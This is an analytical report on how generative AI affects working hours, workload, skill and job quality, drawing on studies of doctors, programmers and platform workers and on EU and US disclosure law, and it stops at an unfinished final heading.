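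Some of the longer hours may come from monitoring rather than from tools that help people work. Among jobs that people can do from home, employees in those more exposed to AI monitoring worked about 2.2 hours more a week after 2020, while self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no such increase. The increase associated with AI was also 2.9 hours smaller where employers found it hardest to keep skilled staff, perhaps because people who could easily leave had the bargaining power to keep more of the benefit as free time.

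Pay was higher in occupations that AI complements, but job satisfaction was not. In Glassdoor reviews, employees in more exposed occupations rated their jobs 0.026 points lower on a five-point scale, a very small difference.

### Saved time as rest in South Korea

By contrast, a survey by two economists at the Bank of Korea found that generative AI reduced its users' working time on average. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) asked a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 about their active working time, excluding breaks and idle time, and how AI had changed the time each task took. Among the 37% who had used generative AI for work in the previous week, active working time fell by an average of 3.8%. About half of these users saw little change, and a few spent more time than before.

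People who saved more time did not report larger increases in output. The correlation between the two was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More than a third of users said their output had fallen. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job. Leisure's share of time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points.

Leisure at work probably explains less of the saving than they suggest. A worker who spends 40 hours at work, 36 of them active, would save about 1.4 hours. If she spent all of it resting at work, her leisure share would rise from 10% to 13.4%, an increase of 3.4 points compared with the reported 1.3. Workers may have gone home earlier instead, or the 1.3 points may describe all workers, including those who don't use AI. The low correlation doesn't settle this either, because it would also be close to zero if everyone produced 10% more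 regardless of how much time they saved.

The results on satisfaction are encouraging but modest. Users rated how AI had changed their satisfaction with work from −5 to +5. Each 1% of working time saved was associated with a rating 0.039 points higher, even after the researchers adjusted for changes in output. At that rate, the average saving of 3.8% would correspond to an increase of about 0.15 points, and a saving of 20% to about 0.8. People who are enthusiastic about AI may overestimate both their savings and their satisfaction, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

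How people spend the remaining time also matters. Suh and Oh asked which tasks gave workers a sense of achievement, and found that the share of time spent on those tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Relatively few users clearly saved time and also spent a larger share of their working time on such tasks. AI saved the most time on problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%), while handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer with AI.

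The Korean and American studies can both be right. The American study used diaries to measure total working hours in occupations exposed to AI, whatever made those hours longer, while the Korean study asked workers to estimate how AI affected their own tasks. A Korean worker could save an hour on reports, spend it on extra requests from a manager who knows she has AI, and not mention those requests in the survey.

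### What computer logs add

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used activity logs, which don't depend on workers' memories, to follow software developers at a company with a "2x mandate", apparently a demand to double output. After developers adopted AI, the number of days a month on which they had logged activity rose from 14.1 to 15.2. The share of activity more than five hours from each developer's normal working time rose from 7% to 11%.

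Developers also submitted about 36% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code that colleagues review. Extra active days accounted for about a third of the increase. When the researchers adjusted for changes that affected all developers in the same month, the increase was about 15%, and extra active days accounted for half of it.

The researchers warn that these figures overstate any change in hours. A developer who used to spend Fridays in meetings had no activity in the log on those days. If AI now lets her submit some code between meetings, Friday counts as an active day, although she works no longer than before.

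ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computers, has far more data but a less reliable comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that the company analysed the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time on email rose by 104% and time on chat by 145%, and every type of activity increased by at least 27%. If these activities made up the whole working day, an eight-hour day would have grown to more than ten hours. Yet ActivTrak (2026) also found that the working day had shrunk by 2% across 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations. The results may conflict because new AI users differ from other employees, or because the software recorded more of their activity after they adopted AI.

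The email figure is weak evidence of AI's effect because it has no comparison group. Microsoft's randomised trial of Copilot had one, and found that people spent less time on email. ActivTrak's wider data are more believable and fit the Berkeley observations better. Multitasking rose by 12% and weekend work by more than 40%, while uninterrupted work fell to its lowest level in three years. These trends don't prove that AI caused the changes either.

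### An easier task, a harder day

AI can reduce the effort of each task and still make the day more tiring. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate aspects of a task such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Developers recorded 445 tasks, 120 of which involved the coding assistant Copilot. Compared with tasks done without AI, they rated the workload about a third lower when they used only Copilot's chatbot and about 45% lower when they used only its in-code suggestions. When they used both, the workload was similar to working without AI, possibly because switching between them took effort.

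If AI makes each task a third less demanding but a developer completes twice as many, the day's total workload rises by a third. Researchers who ask developers about single tasks would report an improvement, but they might find the opposite if they asked how developers feel in the evening.

### Choices that make the job better or worse

Employers decide much of how AI changes work. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) report on generative AI at more than 20 companies, mostly large, long-established employers in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Google helped to fund, held dozens of interviews between 2023 and 2025. AI did not lead to significant layoffs at these companies, but workers increasingly supervised software that did tasks they used to do themselves.

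Supervising machines can be a good job or a bad one. Operators of nuclear plants have intense but interesting and well-paid work, while people who mind factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Generative AI could also create both kinds of work, since checking drafts for mistakes all day is tedious but finding out why a system has gone wrong takes skill.

The companies that used AI for tasks their staff wanted to get rid of had the most promising results. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital network, tested AI that drafts replies to patients and writes up recorded visits, because doctors were doing this paperwork at home in what they call "pajama time". Another hospital system used AI to summarise patients' notes at the end of a shift, since long handovers often made nurses late getting home. Some organisations used AI for tasks that people enjoyed,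 and met resistance.

Companies also differed in who decided how to use the tools. One insurer gave thousands of employees a secure chatbot and a ten-minute tutorial, and let them work out what it was good for. Armstrong and Shah think this freedom improves job quality because workers can ignore a tool they don't trust. But staff at the company the Berkeley researchers studied had the same freedom and still ended up with more work. Workers therefore need some say over how much they are expected to produce with AI, as well as over whether they use it.

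One financial firm worried that its teams were cooperating less as AI spread. Companies often use AI to predict what an in-house expert would say, so that employees don't have to ask. The expert is interrupted less, but a newcomer loses a conversation that might have taught her something and has to finish the project alone.

These comparisons are suggestive at best. The MIT researchers spoke mostly to managers and did not measure job quality before and after. Their interviews also ended before many of the companies had much experience with AI agents.

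Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies agree on when to use AI and when to stop. Their suggestions, which they have not tested, include pausing briefly before important decisions, holding back notifications that aren't urgent, and protecting time with colleagues. Pauses may help people recover, but they don't reduce the workload. The engineer with ten extra hours of code to check needs his manager to remove ten hours of other work or limit how much code he receives.

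### How to tell rest, output and extra load apart

The table sets out when each outcome seems most likely, and what researchers should expect to see in each case.

| Saved time becomes | Most likely when | Active working time | Output | Evening and weekend work | Workload over the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Targets stay the same and people can stop when they finish | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged or falls | Falls |
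| Output | New tasks replace old ones and fit into paid hours | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged | About the same |
| Extra load | New tasks come on top of old ones and nobody plans time for checking | Unchanged or rises | Often rises at first | Rises | Rises |

Breaks, evening work and workload over the whole day distinguish a productive team from an overloaded one. Output figures and contracted hours can't, because both teams produce more in the same official week. Asking people what they do with the time they save doesn't distinguish them either. Most Danish chatbot users who saved time expected to spend it on other tasks, which could be true of both kinds of team.

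An employer could ask the same people about all three before it introduces a tool, then again after three months and after a year, when the novelty has worn off and expectations have had time to rise. The employer should also ask colleagues who don't use the tool but check the work of those who do. Logging every pause would give more precise data on breaks, but it would introduce the kind of monitoring that Amazon's warehouse workers found stressful. A short anonymous questionnaire would be accurate enough to show whether people still take their lunch break.

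## Doctors and programmers tested for lost skill

Researchers can use a questionnaire to find out whether workers still take their lunch break, but they have to test workers to find out whether they could still do their work without AI.

Deskilling can mean that a job requires less skill or that a worker retains less, and either can happen without the other. Beginners who use AI may also never gain a skill. These three effects need separate tests.

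| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the job require less skill? | Compare what employers ask of new recruits before and after AI |
| Do experienced workers lose skill? | Compare the same people's unaided work before and after they start using AI |
| Do learners gain less skill? | Let similar people learn with and without AI, then test everyone without it |

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Across 20 randomised trials, this raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

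In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use AI perform when it is off. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

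The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations. That is only partly reassuring, because the margin of error is about 3 per 100 in either direction.

A change in the patients could explain such a drop. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but included more men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

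Workload is harder to rule out. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. That is an increase from about 42 to 73 per doctor, and tired doctors may miss more. The count covers only diagnostic examinations that met the study's criteria, so the doctors' full workload is unknown. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain adds that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study. The season also changed. The study had no comparison with equally busy centres without AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

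In *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, Reiss reports that Osmani also doubts that doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. But they could change a habit in that time. Eye-tracking research has found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less thoroughly when none appear. Patients would be worse off in either case, but a habit is probably easier to reverse.

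### After the AI was gone

A later trial in Norway suggests that any loss is temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

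| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group did clearly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss is possible, but a loss as large as the one in Poland is unlikely.

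The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which may be the easiest to miss. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

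Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and co-authors in which detection without AI did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only the Polish study. So there is reason to watch for lost skill among doctors, but no good evidence yet that it is common or lasting.

### Programmers learning something new

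The evidence on learners is stronger because it includes a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could read instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

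The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 15% of the marks, though the paper gives it as 17%. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical programmer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors, against one for those with AI, and had to work out the causes themselves.

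AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
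| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Those who asked AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, which seems like little extra time for learning the material.

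However, people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Some of the groups are also tiny. Researchers could test the effect of the approach by randomly giving some learners an assistant that explains concepts but does not write code.

The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and the participants didn't need to know Trio for a job. An employee who did might go back and learn it properly. On the other hand, the assistant used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a chat window. Today's coding agents need much less involvement from the user, so Shen and Tamkin expect them to harm learning more.

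*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that other experiments also repeatedly find better performance with AI but flat or reduced ability without it, and that the outcome depends heavily on how people interact with the tool. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. The support agents at the American software company are a counterexample, since they still worked faster during outages after three months with their assistant. The assistant suggested replies in conversations that the agents had to conduct themselves, whereas the programmers could hand over the whole task.

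### When a firm can hire people who know less

None of these tests shows whether jobs require less skill. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) approaches that question with a mathematical model of a firm. The model shows what would follow from its assumptions, but it contains no data on real employers.

The firm receives problems whose difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A worker with knowledge *x* can solve any problem up to difficulty *x* and has to ask an expert about the rest. Each worker earns

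wage = *w* + ½*kx*²

where *w* pays for the worker's time and *k* sets the premium for knowledge. Because *x* is squared, each extra bit of knowledge costs more than the last. The firm hires more knowledgeable workers until the higher wages would cost more than they save in experts' time. If answering a question takes an expert *t* units of time, the best level is

*x* = (*k* + 2*w*)*t* ÷ 2*k*

With illustrative values of *w* = 0.25, *k* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.8, this gives 0.65, so the firm hires people who can solve 65% of problems alone. The table applies the model's formulas to three ways of adding AI. In each case the AI has a capability of 0.5 and is wrong 10% of the time. Checking its answer takes 0.3 units of time, and redoing a wrong answer takes a worker 0.8 units.

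| Use of AI | Share of problems a worker can solve alone | Workers per 100 problems | Experts per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 100 | 28 |
| Helps workers with problems beyond their knowledge | 48% | 100 | 31 |
| Answers questions that workers used to ask experts | 31% | 100 | 47 |
| Does the easiest half of the problems itself | 94% | 69 | 5 |

When AI helps workers directly or answers their questions, a firm can save on wages by hiring people who know less. Better AI that helps workers directly lowers the required knowledge further, from 48% to 38% as its capability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In these examples, the firm also needs more experts because they have to check the AI's answers.

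The result reverses when AI does the easy problems itself. The firm then needs fewer workers, so paying each of them extra for knowledge costs less. Those workers also have to know enough to check the AI's output. The same technology can therefore raise or lower the skill a job requires, depending on how the employer uses it.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why employers have hired fewer young people in some occupations exposed to AI. Researchers could test it by checking whether job advertisements and hiring tests differ between firms that use AI to assist staff and firms that use it to replace tasks. But the model leaves out learning. It assumes that workers never become experts and that the firm can always hire as many experts as it wants.

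### From producing to checking

Freelancers may face a worse version of this change. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that clients increasingly have AI do routine work and then hire freelancers to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. A writer who spends her day correcting AI drafts gets less practice at writing. Employees might get training elsewhere, but freelancers learn mainly through paid jobs. Rajpal expects AI to eventually take over much of the checking too, which would leave these workers with neither their old skill nor a new one.

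Part of the evidence in this position paper comes from an interview study that Rajpal has not yet published. Its best precedent is translation, where much of the work shifted from translating to correcting machine drafts. Clients pay less for corrections, although correcting a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than translating from scratch.

A lower price per text doesn't always reduce a translator's hourly pay. Suppose a translator earns $100 for a text that takes four hours, or $25 an hour. If a client pays her $50 to correct a machine draft of the same text, she still earns $25 an hour when the work takes two hours, but only $20 an hour when it takes two and a half.

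Checking can therefore require as much skill as producing, or more, while paying less and giving less practice. In Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, clients recognise the knowledge that checking requires and pay for it. Checking may not always prevent learning. The two programmers who had AI write the code and then questioned it had the highest quiz scores, though two people are weak evidence.

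### Are the enjoyable tasks more exposed?

Using a skill can also be one of the pleasures of a job, so workers may lose something even if their output doesn't get worse. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well on qualities such as how much freedom each task gave them and how happy it made them. The researchers then had GPT-4o imitate workers and rate 10,131 tasks, and used an index based on AI patents to identify the tasks most exposed to AI.

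Tasks more exposed to AI scored higher for new ideas, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks involved more in-person contact, attention to emotions and relationship building. This is evidence against the common hope that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people the interesting parts.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers counted differences as small as 0.1 points on a five-point scale, while GPT-4o's ratings typically differed from a human's by 1.1 points. Averaging over thousands of tasks removes random errors, but not a bias that GPT-4o applies to every creative task. When the researchers used only human ratings, the difference for creativity disappeared, while the other six main differences remained. The results on freedom and happiness are therefore more believable than the one on creativity.

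Exposure also doesn't mean AI will take a task away. A designer may enjoy her work more if AI produces ten rough layouts for her to choose from. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work* (2026) points out that studies of this kind don't measure whether workers want a task automated. Ranjit and colleagues recommend giving workers a say in which tasks are automated, a decision managers and suppliers usually make without them.

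### Does lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division, and Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about doctors who use AI. Their reply to the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, calls the change "skill reallocation". If AI watches for growths, a doctor can pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do next. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable, working badly or misleading.

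Rare outages do little to weaken this argument. In a hypothetical clinic, doctors found growths in 28% of examinations before AI was introduced, and now find them in 36% with AI and 22% without it. If the AI fails in one examination in 50, the overall rate is still 35.7%, so patients are much better off despite the lost skill. But if the clinic has AI for only 40% of examinations, the overall rate is 27.6%, slightly worse than before. And if AI adds nothing in practice, as many observational studies of colonoscopy have found, no benefit offsets any loss of unaided skill.

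Errors are a bigger problem, because they occur while the tool is working. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the AI's marks may miss growths it doesn't recognise. Anthropic, which published a summary of the programming experiment and sells AI coding tools, says people will still need the skills to catch errors and guide the AI's output. In that experiment, the programmers with AI did worst at finding errors. More accurate AI would need correcting less often, but people find it harder to stay alert for rare mistakes.

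The argument is weakest when workers are promoted. A junior programmer may never need to understand Trio while AI writes the code, but a senior one may have to decide whether that code is safe to use. One employer can hire experts who trained elsewhere, but that can't work if every employer does it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that existing data mostly track how people use skills they already have, so a shortage of future experts could go unnoticed for years.

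AI may improve enough to do the senior programmer's checking too, and then that skill would also matter less. Some skills already do. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering exact commands to become less important. Employers can reasonably let such skills fade, but they should preserve the ability to judge the AI's work as long as they rely on people to do so.

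### How to test people without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals measure performance both with and without AI, and schedule regular practice without it. If AI helps patients, switching it off could harm them, so simulations or recorded examinations would be safer for routine tests.

Results for individuals are unreliable. Even if a doctor's true detection rate stayed at 28%, the rates measured in two sets of 100 examinations would typically differ by about 6 percentage points through chance, as much as the whole drop in Poland. In the Norwegian trial, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, roughly what chance would produce. Employers should therefore use these tests to judge whether a team needs more practice, not to decide individual bonuses or discipline.

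Researchers also have to make sure that participants really work without AI when they are supposed to. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, even after stricter instructions. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

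## What the law makes employers disclose

An employer may know how often its staff skip lunch or how well they work without AI, but few laws require it to tell anyone. The American measures that deal specifically with AI and jobs ask employers about job losses, while European law concentrates on software that manages people who still have work. (The quota laws in California and New York, which make warehouses tell workers their targets, are an American exception.)

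### Counting the jobs lost to AI

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. As introduced, the bill would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they laid off, how many they hired, how many they retrained and how many positions they left unfilled, in each case substantially because of AI. The department could extend the requirement to some unlisted companies and would publish summaries.

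These figures would improve on the layoff announcements that Challenger collects, because companies would all have to answer the same questions. The number of unfilled positions would be the most useful of the four, since AI has so far reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs.

It would also be the hardest number to get right. A manager who doesn't replace a clerk may have a new chatbot, falling sales and a smaller budget, and the company would have to judge whether AI was a substantial cause. Companies have reason to overstate AI's role if they want to impress investors, or to understate it if they fear bad publicity. The focus on listed companies is another weakness. In Denmark the slowdown in hiring came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and few firms of that size are listed.

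Federal law requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and New York's stricter version covers private employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a question about whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs. The state publishes the notices.

If the invented call centre that needed only 43 of its 100 agents were in New York and dismissed the other 57 at once, it would have to file a notice. But at the industry's estimated turnover of 60% a year, it could shrink to 43 agents in about a year by not replacing those who left, without having to file one. Under the federal bill, it would have to report the 57 unfilled jobs, but only if it was publicly listed and said AI was the reason it left them unfilled.

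Neither rule would reveal that the other 43 agents now handle only hard contacts. The number of people retrained comes closest to describing the work, but a company could count someone as retrained after either a ten-minute tutorial or a six-month course.

### What platforms must tell their workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through apps, such as couriers, taxi drivers and cleaners. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put the number of platform workers at about 43 million. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's rules on algorithms as the first transparency duties of their kind in the EU. Most of these rules protect self-employed people as well as employees.

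Suppose a delivery app's software flags a courier for turning down too many orders. The directive gives her three protections.

1. **Information.** The platform must tell her that it uses automated systems to monitor her and make decisions about her, and what the main criteria are.
2. **A human decision.** Only a person may decide to suspend or close her account, and the platform must give her written reasons.
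3. **The right to contest.** She can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

The directive also bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. It presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

A right to review is valuable because platforms make many mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report that nearly a third of the platform workers the organisation surveyed in Texas had lost access to an app through an automated decision at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. Workers who have lost an account may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the rate among all platform workers could be lower.

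Information about the criteria can also expose unfair rules in software that works as designed. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders for missing work, even when they were ill or on strike. Riders would have struggled to prove this from their own scores alone.

The directive also requires platforms to tell national authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them, and the average weekly hours and income of those who do so regularly. Platforms must update these figures at least every six months. At least every two years, they must evaluate how their automated decisions affect working conditions and share the results with workers' representatives.

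This is the closest any of these laws comes to statistics on job quality. Today outsiders have to survey workers for such figures. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 people in Paris and Bordeaux who earned under €4 an hour after costs, roughly a third of France's minimum wage. But the directive doesn't require platforms to publish the new figures, and an average income that ignored the cost of a bicycle or scooter would overstate what workers keep.

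### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, summarised in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. A day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law.

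A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until national law implements it, so most platform workers can't yet rely on these rights. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, an article from the employment law firm Littler, Parekh and Bell expected the presumption of employment and the limits on automated systems to cause difficulties in some countries. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions, by contrast, warn that some governments plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law.

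The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that implement directives late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delays with the whistleblower directive. Existing law also applies to some of the same practices. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, although drivers who lost their income had to wait for the regulators to act.

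### The AI Act and ordinary employees

People with conventional jobs have to rely on two broader EU laws. The first is the AI Act, which treats many employment systems as high-risk, including AI that screens job applicants, evaluates performance or assigns tasks based on a worker's behaviour. Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026) explain in *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* that high-risk systems face stricter requirements for risk management, data logging and disclosure.

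Most of these duties fall on the companies that supply the software. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that employers have fewer obligations, chiefly to inform workers before using a high-risk system and to ensure human oversight. The duties for employment systems apply from December 2027, instead of the original date of August 2026.

The AI Act's definition of AI also excludes simpler software, so an employer could avoid the Act by choosing a simpler program. For example, a program that issues a warning after 30 idle minutes probably falls outside the definition because it follows a fixed rule, although a worker may find it as stressful as a system that learned the same rule from data.

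Suppliers will have to register high-risk AI systems in a public EU database. The database will show which products are on the market, but not which private employers use them or how many workers they affect.

The AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and exclude the analysis of written text.

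In a call centre, a system that marks an agent down because her voice sounds irritated would be illegal in Dublin but not in Manchester, since the law doesn't apply in the UK. A system that judged her irritated from a transcript of her words would fall outside the ban in both cities. Some British union representatives suspect that call-scoring software assesses tone. A worker in Dublin with the same suspicion could rely on the ban, but she would still need someone to inspect the software.

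### When a lawful system makes a job worse

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets workers see the personal data their employer holds on them and restricts some fully automated decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

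The invented support agent's employer, for example, could have a lawful reason to record the length of each contact, tell her about the recording and delete the data on time. It could still require her to handle 39 contacts a day that take 20 minutes each, which is 13 hours of work. Privacy law would entitle her to see every figure that shows she has fallen behind, but not to have a lower target.

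More firms now face these questions, including fairly small ones. Aloisi and De Stefano report that in an October 2026 Flash Eurobarometer, one of the EU's short opinion surveys, 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies said they used AI or algorithmic management. (Mid-caps are somewhat too large to count as medium-sized.) 36% included performance monitoring among their current uses. Nearly half of the employers surveyed distrusted AI for staffing decisions.

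The share of surveyed companies that use the technology to monitor performance is about 15% if the 36% refers only to users of it, and 36% if it refers to all companies surveyed. The survey combines AI with algorithmic management. It is good evidence that such tools have spread beyond large corporations, but because it counts firms rather than workers, it doesn't show how many people have software setting their pace.

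### The proposed Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission plans to fill some of the gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. It must consult employers' organisations and unions twice before it proposes a law of this kind. In the first round, in December 2025 and January 2026, it heard from 12 trade unions and 22 employer organisations (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The second round ended on 28 September.

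The Commission asked about making automated decisions in algorithmic management more transparent and human-centred, and about protecting employees from excessive monitoring. The other areas it asked about were health and safety, subcontracting, support for workers during digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

The Commission had not published a proposal by the end of November 2026, though Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped for one in early December. *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several. The plan may be modest. Goodger and colleagues point to the Commission's 2025 roadmap, which focuses on enforcing existing protections and limits new action to "targeted complementary measures". The European Parliament wants more, and in December 2025 it called for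 a directive on algorithmic management that would also protect workers' autonomy and mental health.

Any new rights for employees are probably years away. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline to implement it, and most countries missed that deadline. At that pace, employees would get their rights around the end of 2031, long after today's software has changed.

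### What unions, employers and legal scholars want

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) asks for binding EU legislation on algorithmic management, based on the principle that a human should remain in control. industriAll Europe, which represents manufacturing unions, says its members report automated dismissals, invasive surveillance and more intense work. These reports show that the problems exist, but not how common they are.

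BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, argues that job quality in Europe is generally good and that too much regulation would harm competitiveness. Pape writes that the federation also has doubts about a framework for monitoring job quality. It says that existing measures are hard to compare and that strict criteria could create a hierarchy in which some jobs look inferior.

This objection is partly valid against a single score, which Eurofound also rejects. A delivery job with flexible hours may suit a student better than a well-paid office job. But an employer can report whether software sets the pace of work and how often managers overturn its decisions without rating the job as good or bad. The cost of reporting is a more serious concern, particularly for small firms that buy their software and may not know how it works.

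The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want one set of rights for all sectors and technologies. Workers and their representatives would know which systems an employer uses, what data and criteria important decisions are based on, and how working conditions change as a result. Employers would have to assess the risks before introducing a system and throughout its use. They would have to suspend a harmful system and would remain responsible for software they buy.

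The two scholars also argue that consultation is too weak if it happens just before installation, when the employer has already signed the contract. They want collective bargaining over whether to introduce a system and how to design it, and cite the OECD's experiment in three German firms as evidence that involving workers need not reduce productivity.

A general right to information and a right to bargain solve different problems. A worker who learns that software requires a contact every 11 minutes knows why she is falling behind, but may be unable to change the requirement. A union with bargaining rights can ask for a slower pace, but it needs the information first to know what to ask for.

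### Union contracts in the United States

American employees have no general federal right to learn how their employer uses software to manage them, but a union can negotiate such a right in its contract. US labour law requires an employer to give a union, on request, the information it needs for bargaining. A contract can also specify when the employer must announce a new system, or ban the use of monitoring data to discipline workers.

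Equitable Growth surveyed unionised workers about their experiences with contract provisions on automated management and surveillance. Asking members is a useful check on the written agreement, because a clause that requires notice of new software achieves little if supervisors ignore it. But members may not know that a clause exists, or may credit it with good treatment they would have received anyway. Researchers could check for both problems by comparing members' answers with the text of their contracts and with the answers of people in similar jobs without such a clause.

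Union contracts can fit the workplace. A call centre's union might negotiate over scoring, and a warehouse's over idle time. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and an employer usually gives the information to the union alone, so researchers and job applicants would learn about it only if the union chose to share it.

### Who would see the data

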